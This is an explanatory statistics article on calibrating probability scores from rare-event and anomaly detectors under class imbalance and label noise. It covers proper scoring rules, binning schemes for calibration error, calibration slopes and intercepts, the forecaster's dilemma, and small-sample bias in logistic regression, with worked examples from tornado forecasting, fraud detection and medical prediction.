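# Calibration of rare-event and anomaly detection under class imbalance and noisy labels

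## What does a probability mean when the event is rare?

A detector looks for something uncommon, such as a fraudulent payment, a tumour or a failing machine. It gives each case a score, which people tend to read as the probability that the event is present. This reading is correct if the detector is calibrated, so that, for example, about 15 in 100 of the cases given a probability of 0.15 turn out positive. Calibration is hard to achieve and verify because positives are scarce (class imbalance) and some cases are mislabelled (label noise).

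In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into one table:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

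Finley graded himself by the percentage of correct forecasts, which comes to 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have scored 98.2%. Finley's forecasts were still quite informative, which the percentage of correct forecasts does not reflect. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.85% of his all-clears, a ratio of about 33 to 1.

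A classifier sorts cases into classes, here event (positive) and no event (negative), usually by computing a score and comparing it with a cutoff. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases in which the event is present, which in Finley's data is 51 of 2,803, or 1.8%. The detection rate is the share of positives that set off an alarm (28 of 51, or 55%), and the false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that do (72 of 2,752, or 2.6%). A farmer in Kansas wants to know the chance of a tornado given a warning, which neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate measures.

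### Bayes' rule in odds form

Getting from those rates to that chance takes Bayes' rule, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p); the logarithm of the odds is the logit. Write E for the event and A for the evidence, which may be an alarm or one particular score. Bayes' rule holds for the event and for its absence:

P(E | A) = P(A | E) · P(E) / P(A)

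P(not E | A) = P(A | not E) · P(not E) / P(A)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(A), the awkward term, and leaves

odds of E after A = [P(A | E) / P(A | not E)] × odds of E before A.

The bracketed term is the likelihood ratio, which for an alarm equals the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Finley's likelihood ratio was about 21 and his prior odds were 51 to 2,752. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 28 to 72, which matches the table.

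If a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the base rate is 1%, the likelihood ratio is 18 and the prior odds are 1 to 99. The odds that an alarm is correct are then 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 10,000 cases, 100 are positive and 90 of these set off the alarm, as do 495 of the 9,900 negatives, so 90 of the 585 alarms are correct.

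Catching more positives would hardly help, since even if the detector caught all of them, only 17% of alarms would be correct. Halving the false-alarm rate to 2.5% instead would raise that share to 27%, because almost all alarms come from the larger class. For half of the alarms to be correct at this base rate, the likelihood ratio has to reach 99.

A base rate from one setting may also not hold in another. Where 10% of cases are positive, two in three of the same detector's alarms are correct, but where 0.1% are positive, fewer than two in a hundred are. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give a medical example: university hospitals may treat more patients with a given disease than regional ones, and a model built where the disease is common tends to overstate risk where it is rarer. In prior shift, the base rate changes but positives look the same in both places,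 and so do negatives. The likelihood ratio then carries over, and only the prior odds need replacing. The same reasoning applies when the class mix in the training data is changed deliberately.

The 15% is an average over every case that set off the alarm, including some that scored far above the cutoff and others that barely cleared it. Each score has its own likelihood ratio, so the probability of the event might be 60% for one alarm and 3% for another. A calibrated score preserves this difference, which is lost if only the alarm is reported.

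### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration depends on the numerical values of the scores, while discrimination depends only on how well the scores rank positives above negatives. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It is 0.5 for no discrimination and 1 for a perfect ranking.

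A model can rank cases well without being calibrated, or be calibrated without ranking them well. Suppose a model gives 0.04 to every positive and 0.02 to every negative. Its ranking is perfect, but all the cases it scores at 4% are positive. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but put every woman below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery. The real ADNEX was mildly miscalibrated in the same direction. In 894 women, about half of them with malignant tumours, it had an AUROC of 0.91 but underestimated risk, with 23% more cancers than its probabilities added up to.

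AUROC is meant to measure only ranking, so a high value does not show that a model's probabilities can be trusted. Some researchers conclude that AUROC is misleading when events are rare, because a high value can occur alongside many false alarms. The 2024 guidance reasonably rejects this criticism, since AUROC does measure ranking.

The opposite failure is a model that gives every case the base rate. If 1% of cases are positive, a model that assigns 0.01 to every case is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one case from another. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers, including a dummy that always outputs the class frequencies, on a suite of real tabular datasets. The dummy had the best average rank on one calibration index. Only the weakest classifiers tended to do worse than the dummy on log loss, a measure defined below that also responds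 to discrimination.

Definitions of calibration vary in strictness. The loosest requires only that the average prediction match the base rate. The one used here requires the observed event rate to match the prediction at every value of p. The strictest requires the probability to be right for every combination of the model's inputs, which Van Calster and colleagues called utopian in 2019. A calibrated 15% therefore describes a group of cases with the same score, whose true risks may well differ.

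### Why the number itself matters

Let a false alarm cost F and a missed event cost M, and let right decisions cost nothing. For a case with probability p, acting costs (1−p)F on average and holding back costs pM. Acting is cheaper when (1−p)F < pM, which rearranges to

p > F/(F+M).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general rule, in which F and M each become the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right one. Under this rule, refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate.

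Suppose that checking a legitimate payment costs a bank $20 and letting a fraud through costs $980. Checking is then worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 20/(20 + 980), or 2%, so the 15% alarm from before is worth a check even though it is wrong about five times in six. Now suppose the model assigns a 3% probability of fraud to each of 1,000 payments, but only 1% of them are fraudulent. The bank checks them all and spends $19,800 on the 990 legitimate ones, whereas leaving them alone would have cost $9,800 for the ten frauds. The overestimate therefore costs the bank $10,000, even if the model ranks all payments correctly by risk.

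Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a similar case, a validation of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the customary 20% treatment threshold, doctors using QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. Doctors using NICE Framingham would select 206, nearly twice as many, even though its AUROC was slightly higher.

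When the costs of errors are the same in every case, an analyst doesn't need probabilities and can choose the cutoff on the raw score that minimizes past costs. This amounts to recalibrating the model at one point. It fails when costs differ from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraud gains $20, refusing a legitimate payment loses $20, approving a fraud loses the whole amount x, and approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of x. These figures imply that the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud, p, exceeds (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x). That threshold is about 15% for a $100 payment and under 4% for a $1,000 one. No single cutoff works for both, so the bank needs a probability it can compare with the threshold for each payment.

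The cost rule also explains what went wrong with Finley's percentage. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, restate the known result that accuracy measures decision cost if both errors cost the same. Equal costs put the threshold at one half. Finley's warnings were right 28% of the time, so on that assumption the best policy was never to warn, which gives Gilbert's 98.2%. If instead a false alarm costs F and a missed tornado costs M, Finley's forecasts cost 72F + 23M and never warning costs 51M, so his warnings were better than none if a missed tornado was worse than about 2.6 false alarms.

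### Brier score and log loss

Costs are often unknown, or differ between the people who use a forecast, and then it helps to grade the probabilities directly. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not improve by "hedging", meaning by stating something other than what they believed. In its modern form, for n cases with predicted probability p and outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the Brier score is

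Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)².

Brier's own version added up the squared errors for both classes, so its values are twice as large. The other standard score, log loss, is

log loss = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ].

Lower is better for both. They are proper scoring rules, which, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the term, means that a forecaster who believes the probability is q gets the best expected score by reporting q. They are strictly proper because no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

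q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only at p = q. Absolute error, |p − y|, lacks this property. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), which is smallest at p = 0 for any q below one half. A forecaster can therefore minimize expected absolute error on a rare event by always giving it a probability of zero.

Even proper scores are hard to interpret when positives are rare. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, notes that predicting the base rate for everyone gives a Brier score equal to the base rate times one minus the base rate. At a base rate of 1% that is 0.0099, which looks excellent but reflects only how rare the event is. Predicting zero for everyone gives 0.0100. Comparing a forecast's score with that of the constant base-rate forecast is more informative.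 In Finley's table, probabilities of 28% and 0.85% for his two forecasts give a Brier score of 0.0153, against 0.0179 for a constant 1.8%, an improvement of 14%. The improvement is slightly overstated because the probabilities come from the same data. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got the same figure, 0.142, with his own formula in his reply to Finley, 65 years before Brier's paper.

The Brier score and log loss treat small probabilities differently. If the true risk is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%, the expected Brier score is less than 1% above its best attainable value, while the expected log loss is about 25% above its own. Log loss becomes infinite if an event happens after a forecast of exactly zero. Flores and colleagues explain the difference in terms of decisions. Up to a constant, the Brier score is the average loss from a model's decisions over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted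 equally, while log loss puts extra weight on the extremes. When missing a rare event does serious harm, the decision threshold is near zero, so log loss gives more weight to the decisions that matter. Neither weighting will match a particular user's needs exactly. Critics object that the Brier score counts thresholds no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues agree, and propose versions of both scores that average only over a plausible range.

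A good Brier score or log loss does not guarantee that a model is well calibrated, because both measure discrimination as well as calibration. Calibration needs a separate check, and the definition of calibration used in that check matters a lot when the class is rare.

### Calibration of the top prediction and of each class

Much work on machine-learning classifiers examines only the top prediction, the class to which the model gives the highest probability. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) gives two definitions of calibration. A model is confidence-calibrated if its top predictions with probability p are correct a fraction p of the time. It is class-wise calibrated if, for each class, when the model gives that class probability p, the case belongs to it a fraction p of the time.

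Confidence calibration pools the classes, so it can hide large errors on a rare one. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with confidence 0.9. It predicts "no event" in 950 cases and is right in 883, and it predicts "event" in the other 50 and is right in 17. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 predictions are right, which matches the 90% confidence. But the event occurred in only 34% of the cases where the model gave it a probability of 0.9. The model was right slightly more than 90% of the time when it predicted "no event", and this offset its large overestimate for the event. Class-wise calibration reveals the problem because it measures how often the event occurred among cases given the same event probability.

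With two classes, it is enough to check the event's probability, since the other class's probability is one minus it. The common class can still dominate the result if the calibration measure weights groups of cases by their size, as the widely used expected calibration error (ECE) does. The risk is greater with many labels. Henning and colleagues, who study systems that assign medical codes to clinical notes, show that when all the codes are pooled, overconfidence on one can cancel underconfidence on another. A user may then trust the probability for a particular code because the system looks well calibrated across all of them.

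## How can calibration be checked when there are few positive cases?

Models seldom give two cases exactly the same probability, so the usual check of calibration groups cases with similar predictions into bins and compares averages. For a single event, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |o_m − p_m|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n_m is the number of cases in bin m, n is the total, o_m is the share of the bin's cases that turned out positive, and p_m is their average predicted probability.

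If a model gives every case a probability of 1% when the event happens in 0.1% of cases, all the cases fall in one bin and the ECE is 0.010 − 0.001 = 0.009. This ECE is small even though the predicted probability is ten times too high.

The ECE is small here because it measures gaps in units of probability, and both the base rate and the average prediction are low. No bin's gap can exceed o_m + p_m, so the ECE can't exceed the base rate plus the average prediction. If both are 1%, the ECE can be at most 0.02. A model would reach that maximum by giving probability 1 to 1% of the cases, all of them negative, and 0 to everything else. Like the dummy classifier described earlier, a model with a low ECE may discriminate poorly. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (Sarkar, 2026) reports small ECEs on a ten-class problem for networks whose predictions were close to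 uniform.

### Choosing the bins

The simplest method is to group predictions into bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. When the event is rare, nearly all cases land in the lowest bin, where errors can cancel. If a model predicts 0.5% for half of the bin and 3.5% for the other half, and the true rate is 2% in both, the bin shows no gap between the average prediction and the observed rate. The other bins hold so few cases that chance alone creates a gap. If five cases each have a true probability of 0.8 and the model predicts exactly that, the observed share of positives can only be a multiple of 0.2, and it differs from 0.8 by 0.13 on average.

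Equal-count bins, often called adaptive, avoid tiny bins by putting the same number of cases in each, but they can mix high predictions with low ones. If a model gives more than 0.5 to 80 cases out of 10,000, ten equal-count bins will put those 80 in the top bin with 920 others, many of them near zero, and average them all together. Henning and colleagues found that under this scheme the rarer a label was, the better calibrated it appeared, although models usually do better on common labels. Dropping all predictions below a small cutoff would remove the many cases near zero, but there is no obvious way to choose the cutoff, and the check would then miss positives to which the model gave almost no probability.

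Their own scheme, for systems that attach several labels to each text, works as follows:

1. Treat each label as a separate yes-or-no problem.
2. Split its cases at a probability of 0.5 into positive predictions (0.5 or more) and negative predictions.
3. Cut each side into equal-count bins, by default five per side with at least five cases in each. Use fewer bins if a side can't fill them, and one bin per side if either side has fewer than ten cases. A label that the model never predicts gets ten bins of negative predictions.
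4. Average the gaps over the bins without weighting them by size, then average over the labels.

The unweighted average in the last step changes the result. Five bins of positive predictions count as much as five bins of negative ones, even if negative predictions are a hundred times as common.

Henning and colleagues tried this on two collections of text: RCV1, with about 800,000 news stories and 103 topics, and MIMIC-III, with about 53,000 hospital notes and 8,930 medical codes. On the RCV1 validation data, 73% of the non-empty equal-width bins held ten cases or fewer, against 22% under the new scheme. On MIMIC-III the shares were 40% and 2%. They then used the scheme to compare ways of training BERT, a small language model that developers often adapt into a classifier. Calibration errors on the RCV1 test set, in percentage points, were:

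| Training method | All topics | Common topics | Middling topics | Rare topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 7.8 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Positives count double | 9.0 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Positives weighted by rarity | 14.8 | 6.3 | 13.8 | 20.4 |
| Oversampling of rare topics | 9.4 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Focal loss | 5.4 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

Rare topics have fewer than 100 training examples, and common ones have at least 1,000. Focal loss gives less weight to cases that the model already gets right with confidence. The other three adjustments raised the calibration error, most on rare topics.

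The MIMIC-III results are harder to interpret. With ordinary training, a version of BERT for biomedical text had a calibration error of 14.4 points on common codes and 16.3 on moderately common ones, but only 2.2 on the 7,909 rare ones, so the average over all codes was 3.8. Many rare codes have near-zero error because the model hardly ever predicts them and each appears in the test set about once on average. A much more accurate model built for medical coding did better on common and moderately common codes but had a higher average error, 5.9, probably because it does predict some of the rare ones. The new scheme therefore doesn't solve the problem in the opening example. A model that gives 1% to every case never reaches 0.5, so all its bins hold negative predictions, and its error is still 0.009.

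Small bins also remain a problem. When a label has fewer than ten positive predictions, one bin of perhaps five cases supplies half of the label's error, and chance alone could make that half amount to six or seven points. Henning and colleagues tried nine combinations of bin number and minimum size on RCV1, and the ranking of models stayed the same. This supports comparisons between models but gives little evidence about the absolute values. The noise is minor on the full test set, where rare topics average about 1,600 positives each.

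Noise matters more in their test of two large language models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, because it had only about 11 positives per rare topic. The models were slow to run, so the test used only 5,000 RCV1 stories. They obtained confidence either from the probability the model assigned to the first token of a topic's name or by asking the model for a number between 0 and 1, and neither method was consistently better. Without examples in the prompt, the calibration error was 20 to 28 points. When the prompt included similar stories with their topics, the error fell to 8.0 to 9.8 points, which is close to BERT with ordinary training (7.9) and worse than BERT with focal loss (6.7). Both language models are now old, and a newer one might do better.

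### How many events a check needs

No binning scheme can create information that the positives don't supply. If a bin holds n cases and the true rate is q, the observed rate has a standard error of √(q(1−q)/n). Dividing by q gives the relative error,

√((1−q)/(nq)),

which for small q is close to one over the square root of the expected number of events. A relative error of 20% therefore takes about 25 events. At a rate of 1% that means about 2,500 cases in the bin, and at 0.1% about 25,000. One standard error is also a loose standard, since the estimate misses by more than that about one time in three. For a 95% interval of plus or minus 20%, the bin needs about 95 events, or 9,500 cases at a 1% rate.

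A test set of 10,000 cases with 100 positives can support about four bins of 25 positives each, which gives a relative error of around 20% in each bin's observed positive rate. With ten bins of ten positives each, the relative error would be around 32%, and a reader could mistake that scatter for miscalibration.

Detecting that a probability is wrong by a factor of ten takes far less data than detecting that it is wrong by a fifth. In the opening example, if the model's 1% is right, 500 cases should produce five events, and the chance of seeing none is 0.7%. At the true rate of 0.1%, none is the most likely result. These calculations assume correct labels. If one negative in a thousand is mislabeled as positive, an event with a true rate of 0.1% will look twice as common.

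### Ratio, intercept and slope

When positives are scarce, it makes sense to compute one or two summary numbers from all of them before dividing them among bins. The observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. In the opening example it is 0.1, which is a tenfold overprediction. For a rare event, the ratio's relative standard error is about one over the square root of the number of events, or about 20% with 25 events.

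The ratio can miss errors that cancel. Consider an invented detector with 100,000 test cases:

| Predicted probability | Cases | Expected events | Observed events | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90,000 | 90 | 270 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 0.3 |
| All | 100,000 | 380 | 420 | 1.1 |

The overall ratio is 1.1 and the ECE is 0.003, so by either number the detector looks fine. In fact it understates the lowest risks threefold and overstates the highest more than threefold. A calibration slope reveals this. The analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the logit of the prediction,

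logit(true probability) = a + b · logit(p),

and a calibrated model gives a = 0 and b = 1. Here b is about 0.55, which means that the predictions are too extreme: on the logit scale, the detector makes differences between cases nearly twice as large as they should be. The slope needs events too. For a rare event its standard error is roughly one over the square root of the number of events, divided by the standard deviation of the predicted logits among positives.

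The meaning of the intercept a depends on whether the slope is fitted with it. With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept measures whether predictions are too high or too low overall. For the invented detector it is +0.12, in line with an O/E slightly above 1. Fitted together with the slope, it is −2.0. It then describes cases with a predicted probability of one half, where the logit is zero, and the detector has no such cases. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, a study of respiratory infections, reports one such joint regression for each of 18 pathogens, with an average slope of 0.41 and an average intercept of −2.65. The researchers took the negative intercept to mean that the probabilities were too high on average. The slope does show overconfidence, but the intercept can't show over-prediction by itself, since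 the invented detector has an intercept of −2.0 and predicts too few events. The models' average Brier score was 0.0838, only slightly better than the 0.0847 from giving every patient the prevalence.

A slope near 1 can also mislead when taken alone. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* reports on a test set of about 143 patients, 13 of whom died. The random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, had a slope of 1.09, but the intercepts of all the models lay between −1.00 and −1.91. At a slope of 1, an intercept of −1 means that the true odds are about 37% of the predicted odds. The lowest Brier score, 0.085, was worse than the 0.0826 obtained by predicting the base rate for every patient. Thirteen deaths are far too few to check calibration in separate bins, but they can fix an intercept to within about 0.3 if the slope is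 held at 1, which is enough to detect an error this large.

Two numbers describe only a straight line, so a plot is still useful. A reliability plot shows the observed rate in each bin against the average prediction. On ordinary axes, the two lowest rows of the table above nearly overlap in the corner, and the threefold error at 0.1% is invisible. On logit axes, the three predictions sit at −6.9, −4.6 and −1.4, and the observed rates at −5.8, −4.6 and −2.8, so the line is visibly too flat. A bin without events has no finite logit. Choosing bins with equal sums of predicted probability can help avoid this, because each bin then has the same expected number of events. With 25 events in a bin, its point has a standard error of about 0.2 on the logit scale.

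### Why grouping by the true outcome misleads

A natural way to give the rare class more attention is to look only at the true positives and ask what probability the model gave them. This goes wrong even for a perfect model. Suppose a calibrated model gives 2% of cases a probability of 0.30 and the rest 0.002. Of 100,000 cases, 2,000 get 0.30 and produce 600 events, while the other 98,000 produce 196. The average prediction among the 796 positives is

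(600 × 0.30 + 196 × 0.002) / 796 ≈ 0.23.

Each of this model's probabilities is exactly right, but anyone who expects true positives to get high probabilities will call it badly underconfident on the rare class.

The general result takes two steps. Let π be the base rate. The average prediction among positives is the average of p times the outcome, divided by π. If the model is calibrated, the outcome averages p among cases with prediction p, so the numerator becomes the average of p². Hence

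average p among positives = (average of p²) / π = π + (variance of p) / π.

This equals 1 only if every prediction is 0 or 1. For a calibrated model, it depends on how widely the predictions spread, which reflects discrimination, so it can be low just because the event is hard to predict.

If the developer acts on the mistaken diagnosis and raises every 0.30 to 0.90, the average prediction among positives rises to 0.68, and the average squared error on positives falls from 0.61 to 0.25. But only 30% of the cases raised to 0.90 are positive. The Brier score over all cases rises from 0.0062 to 0.0134, which is worse than the 0.0079 from predicting the base rate for every case.

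*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave the general problem its name. A forecaster who is judged only after catastrophes does best by always predicting a catastrophe. The paper showed the problem in a simulation where each outcome was the sum of a signal and some noise, and the noise had twice the variance of the signal. One forecaster knew the signal and reported it, another always forecast the long-run average of zero, and an "extremist" reported the signal plus 2.5. Over 10,000 draws, their mean squared errors were 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, they were 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the extremist had the lowest error. The paper points to the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official in 2012 for failing to warn the public. The supreme court acquitted the scientists three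 years later.

They recommend grouping cases by the forecast and, for those who want to stress extreme events, using proper scoring rules that put more weight on the relevant range of values. These rules are similar to the threshold-weighted Brier score and log loss that Flores and colleagues propose. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses supermarket sales to explain why cases should be grouped by forecast rather than by outcome. Every item that sold nothing on a given day was over-forecast, because no sensible forecast of sales is below zero, and even an ideal forecast will usually have been too low for the items that sold the most. In contrast, the average sales of all items with a forecast of ten should be ten.

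*Towards a data-driven system for personalized cervical cancer risk stratification* reports Brier scores for six models separately by each woman's true state. The scores ran from 0.02 to 0.08 for women in a normal state and from 0.70 to 0.86 for those with high-grade changes, and the paper concludes that the models were strongly biased towards the normal state. That may be true, but these scores can't establish it, because even the perfect model above scores 0.0013 on its negatives and 0.61 on its positives. The same caution applies to calibration errors reported separately for true anomalies and true normal cases, as in some work on computer logs.

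Comparing such scores across datasets can also mislead. Hoessly considers three populations in which half of the cases are positive. A perfect forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 if every case has a risk of one half, about 0.17 if risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and zero if every risk is 0 or 1. A noisy forecaster in the second population can therefore score better than a perfect one in the first.

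### Do models underestimate the rare class?

Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, claimed that models trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probabilities of minority-class cases, even when overall calibration looks good. The claim has lasted: *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) reports it as something they showed. To measure the effect they proposed a stratified Brier score, which is the Brier score computed once for each class:

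- on the positives, the average of (1 − p)²
- on the negatives, the average of p²

The model for this was the way analysts split accuracy into a detection rate and a rate of correct all-clears.

"Underestimate the probabilities for minority-class cases" can mean that true positives get probabilities well below 1, or that more than a fraction p of the cases given probability p turn out positive. Only the second is miscalibration. The first is true of every calibrated model of an event that nobody can fully predict. A score computed separately for each true class can't distinguish the two.

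Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025), in *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class*, make this objection to Wallace and Dahabreh's 2014 follow-up paper, writing that its conclusions rested largely on estimates that were "small, as opposed to too small". They give a counterexample from a simulation with an average event probability of about 0.0022, where none of a million cases had a true probability above 0.06. A model that predicted every one of those probabilities exactly would still give each positive 0.06 or less, and so would get a poor split score.

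The 2014 paper also offered a theoretical reason, a known bias in logistic regression on small samples. When the base rate is π̃ and the sample has n cases, the fitted intercept is off on average by about

(π̃ − 0.5) / (n π̃ (1 − π̃)).

For a rare event, the bias of logistic regression is negative, so the model underestimates the event's probability. Phelps and colleagues calculate a bias of −0.049 on the logit scale for 500 cases at a 2% base rate, which would turn a true probability of 50% into 48.8% and a true 2% into about 1.9%. With ten expected positives in the sample, chance alone moves the estimated base rate by about 30% of its value either way, so the bias is much smaller than the noise. This bias is also particular to logistic regression. Phelps and colleagues show that some decision trees overestimate the rare class.

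Wallace and Dahabreh's remedy was to draw many balanced bootstrap samples (random samples, with replacement, in which both classes are equally common), fit and calibrate a model on each, and average the results. They reported a drastic improvement on the minority class with little effect on overall calibration. The improvement is what one would expect from the arithmetic. Suppose the two class scores get equal weight. For a case with true probability q, the forecast p that minimizes the expected total satisfies

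p/(1−p) = [q/(1−q)] × [(1−π)/π],

which is the right probability for a population in which half of the cases are positive. That is also the probability a model learns when its developer calibrates it on balanced samples. So the remedy aims at the very forecast that the split score prefers. In the earlier example, where π is 0.8%, it would turn 0.30 into 0.98 and 0.002 into 0.20. The average prediction would be 22%, about 27 times the true rate. Little effect on overall calibration is hard to square with this, unless some later step restores the true base rate. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found the same direction of error in logistic regression. Models trained on rebalanced data strongly overestimated the rare class, more so the rarer it was, and ranked cases no better.

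The 2012 claim is partly right. A model can have good overall calibration, measured by ECE or the Brier score, and still make serious errors at the few high probabilities that matter most, as the invented detector showed. These errors can be found by counting the events among the cases with high predictions. A model may underestimate the rare class, overestimate it, or do neither, and the evidence does not support a general rule that it underestimates.

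A model with accurate small probabilities will almost never flag a positive if its user applies a cutoff of 0.5. The fault is in the cutoff, which the user can move without changing the probabilities. *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* (Collell, Prelec and Patil, 2018) describes a method that averages models trained on ordinary bootstrap samples, which keep the natural class mix. The method then divides each class's probability by its base rate and chooses the class with the larger result. If the rare class has a base rate of 0.2 and a case gets a probability of 0.3 for it, the scores are 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, so the method chooses the rare class even though its probability is below one half. This rule gives the best average of the detection rate and the share of negatives correctly classified.

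## Why do models trained on imbalanced data misjudge rare classes?

Rarity alone does not distort a model's probabilities. Log loss is a proper score at any base rate, so a model that can express the true probabilities will approach them, given enough positives, whether the event happens in half of all cases or in one in a thousand. Logistic regression even gets the average right by construction. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit it, minimizes log loss on the training data, and at the minimum the derivative with respect to the intercept is zero, which means

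Σ (y − p) = 0.

The predicted probabilities add up to the number of events in the training data. When a model misjudges a rare class, it is usually because it had few positives to learn from, overfitted the training data, or was tested on data with a different class mix.

### Too few events

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warned that logistic regression "can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events". In their data, pairs of countries were at war in only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations. Their argument is about the intercept and is easiest to follow in an intercept-only model.

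Such a model estimates the base rate as events divided by cases and then takes the logit. Suppose the true rate is 1% and a sample of 1,000 cases is as likely to contain 5 events as 15. The two estimates, 0.5% and 1.5%, average exactly 1%. Their logits are −5.29 and −4.18, which average −4.74, while the logit of 1% is −4.60. The logit falls faster below 1% than it rises above it, so misses on the low side count for more. In general, the bias is about half the second derivative of the logit times the variance of the estimated rate, π(1−π)/n. That works out to the formula that Phelps and colleagues used against the claim of a general underestimate, which King and Zeng derive for a model with one predictor whose coefficient is known. For a rare event it comes to roughly −1 divided by twice the number of events:

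| Cases | Events | Bias of the intercept | Standard error of the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | −0.05 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | −0.0005 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 10 | −0.05 | 0.32 |

The first two rows have the same base rate, but their bias differs by a factor of 100. The first and last rows have the same bias despite very different base rates. This fits Allison's point in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, a blog post on King and Zeng's article, that the problem "is not specifically the rarity of events". King and Zeng's simulations also support this. They used ordinary and corrected logistic regression to estimate the ratio of the risks at a high and a low value of a single predictor. The two estimates differed by 0.63 on average with 1,000 cases and about 28 events, and by 0.54 with 20,000 cases and about 30 events. The true ratio was about 7 in both settings.

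The bias is small relative to the standard error, and it doesn't make the probabilities too low on average. In the intercept-only model, the estimated rate is right on average, although its logit is not. With predictors, the predictions still have to add up to the number of events, and King and Zeng note that the slope usually errs in the opposite direction from the intercept to compensate. If the model understates some risks, it has to overstate others.

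### Too many predictors for the events

Overfitting is a bigger problem. With 25 frauds and ten predictors, some predictor will be unusually common among the frauds by chance, and the regression will give it weight. That pattern won't hold for new frauds, so the model's high predictions will be too high and its low ones too low.

Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016) measured this in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, simulating 1,000 datasets with ten predictors for each of 45 scenarios. The table shows calibration slopes, averaged over the datasets, for five scenarios in which the predictors had fairly weak effects.

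| Cases | Expected events | Slope, maximum likelihood | Slope, ridge | Excess in average prediction, Firth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 0.43 | 1.28 | 18% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.51 | 1.35 | 18% |
| 500 | 50 | 0.61 | 1.16 | 8% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 9% |
| 3,000 | 150 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 3% |

The number of events again matters far more than the number of cases. With 30 events in 3,000 cases, a calibration slope of 0.51 means that a case with a predicted risk of 10% has a true risk of about 3%, and one with a predicted risk of 0.1% has a true risk of about 0.3%. The model therefore overestimates risk for the cases a detector is meant to find, whereas the usual complaint about imbalanced data is that models underestimate it.

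The usual remedy is a penalty on large coefficients. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients to the loss but leaves the intercept out, so the average prediction still matches the event rate while individual predictions move towards it. In almost every scenario, ridge had the smallest errors in individual probabilities. With 30 events in 3,000 cases, its root mean squared error was 0.60 percentage points, against 0.84 for maximum likelihood. However, its average slopes were above 1 because it overstates small risks and understates large ones. A strong penalty can therefore produce the underestimate that people blame on imbalance. The slopes also varied widely between datasets. With 25 events, the ridge slope had a standard deviation of 0.85, so any single model's predictions could be much too close to the average or still too extreme.

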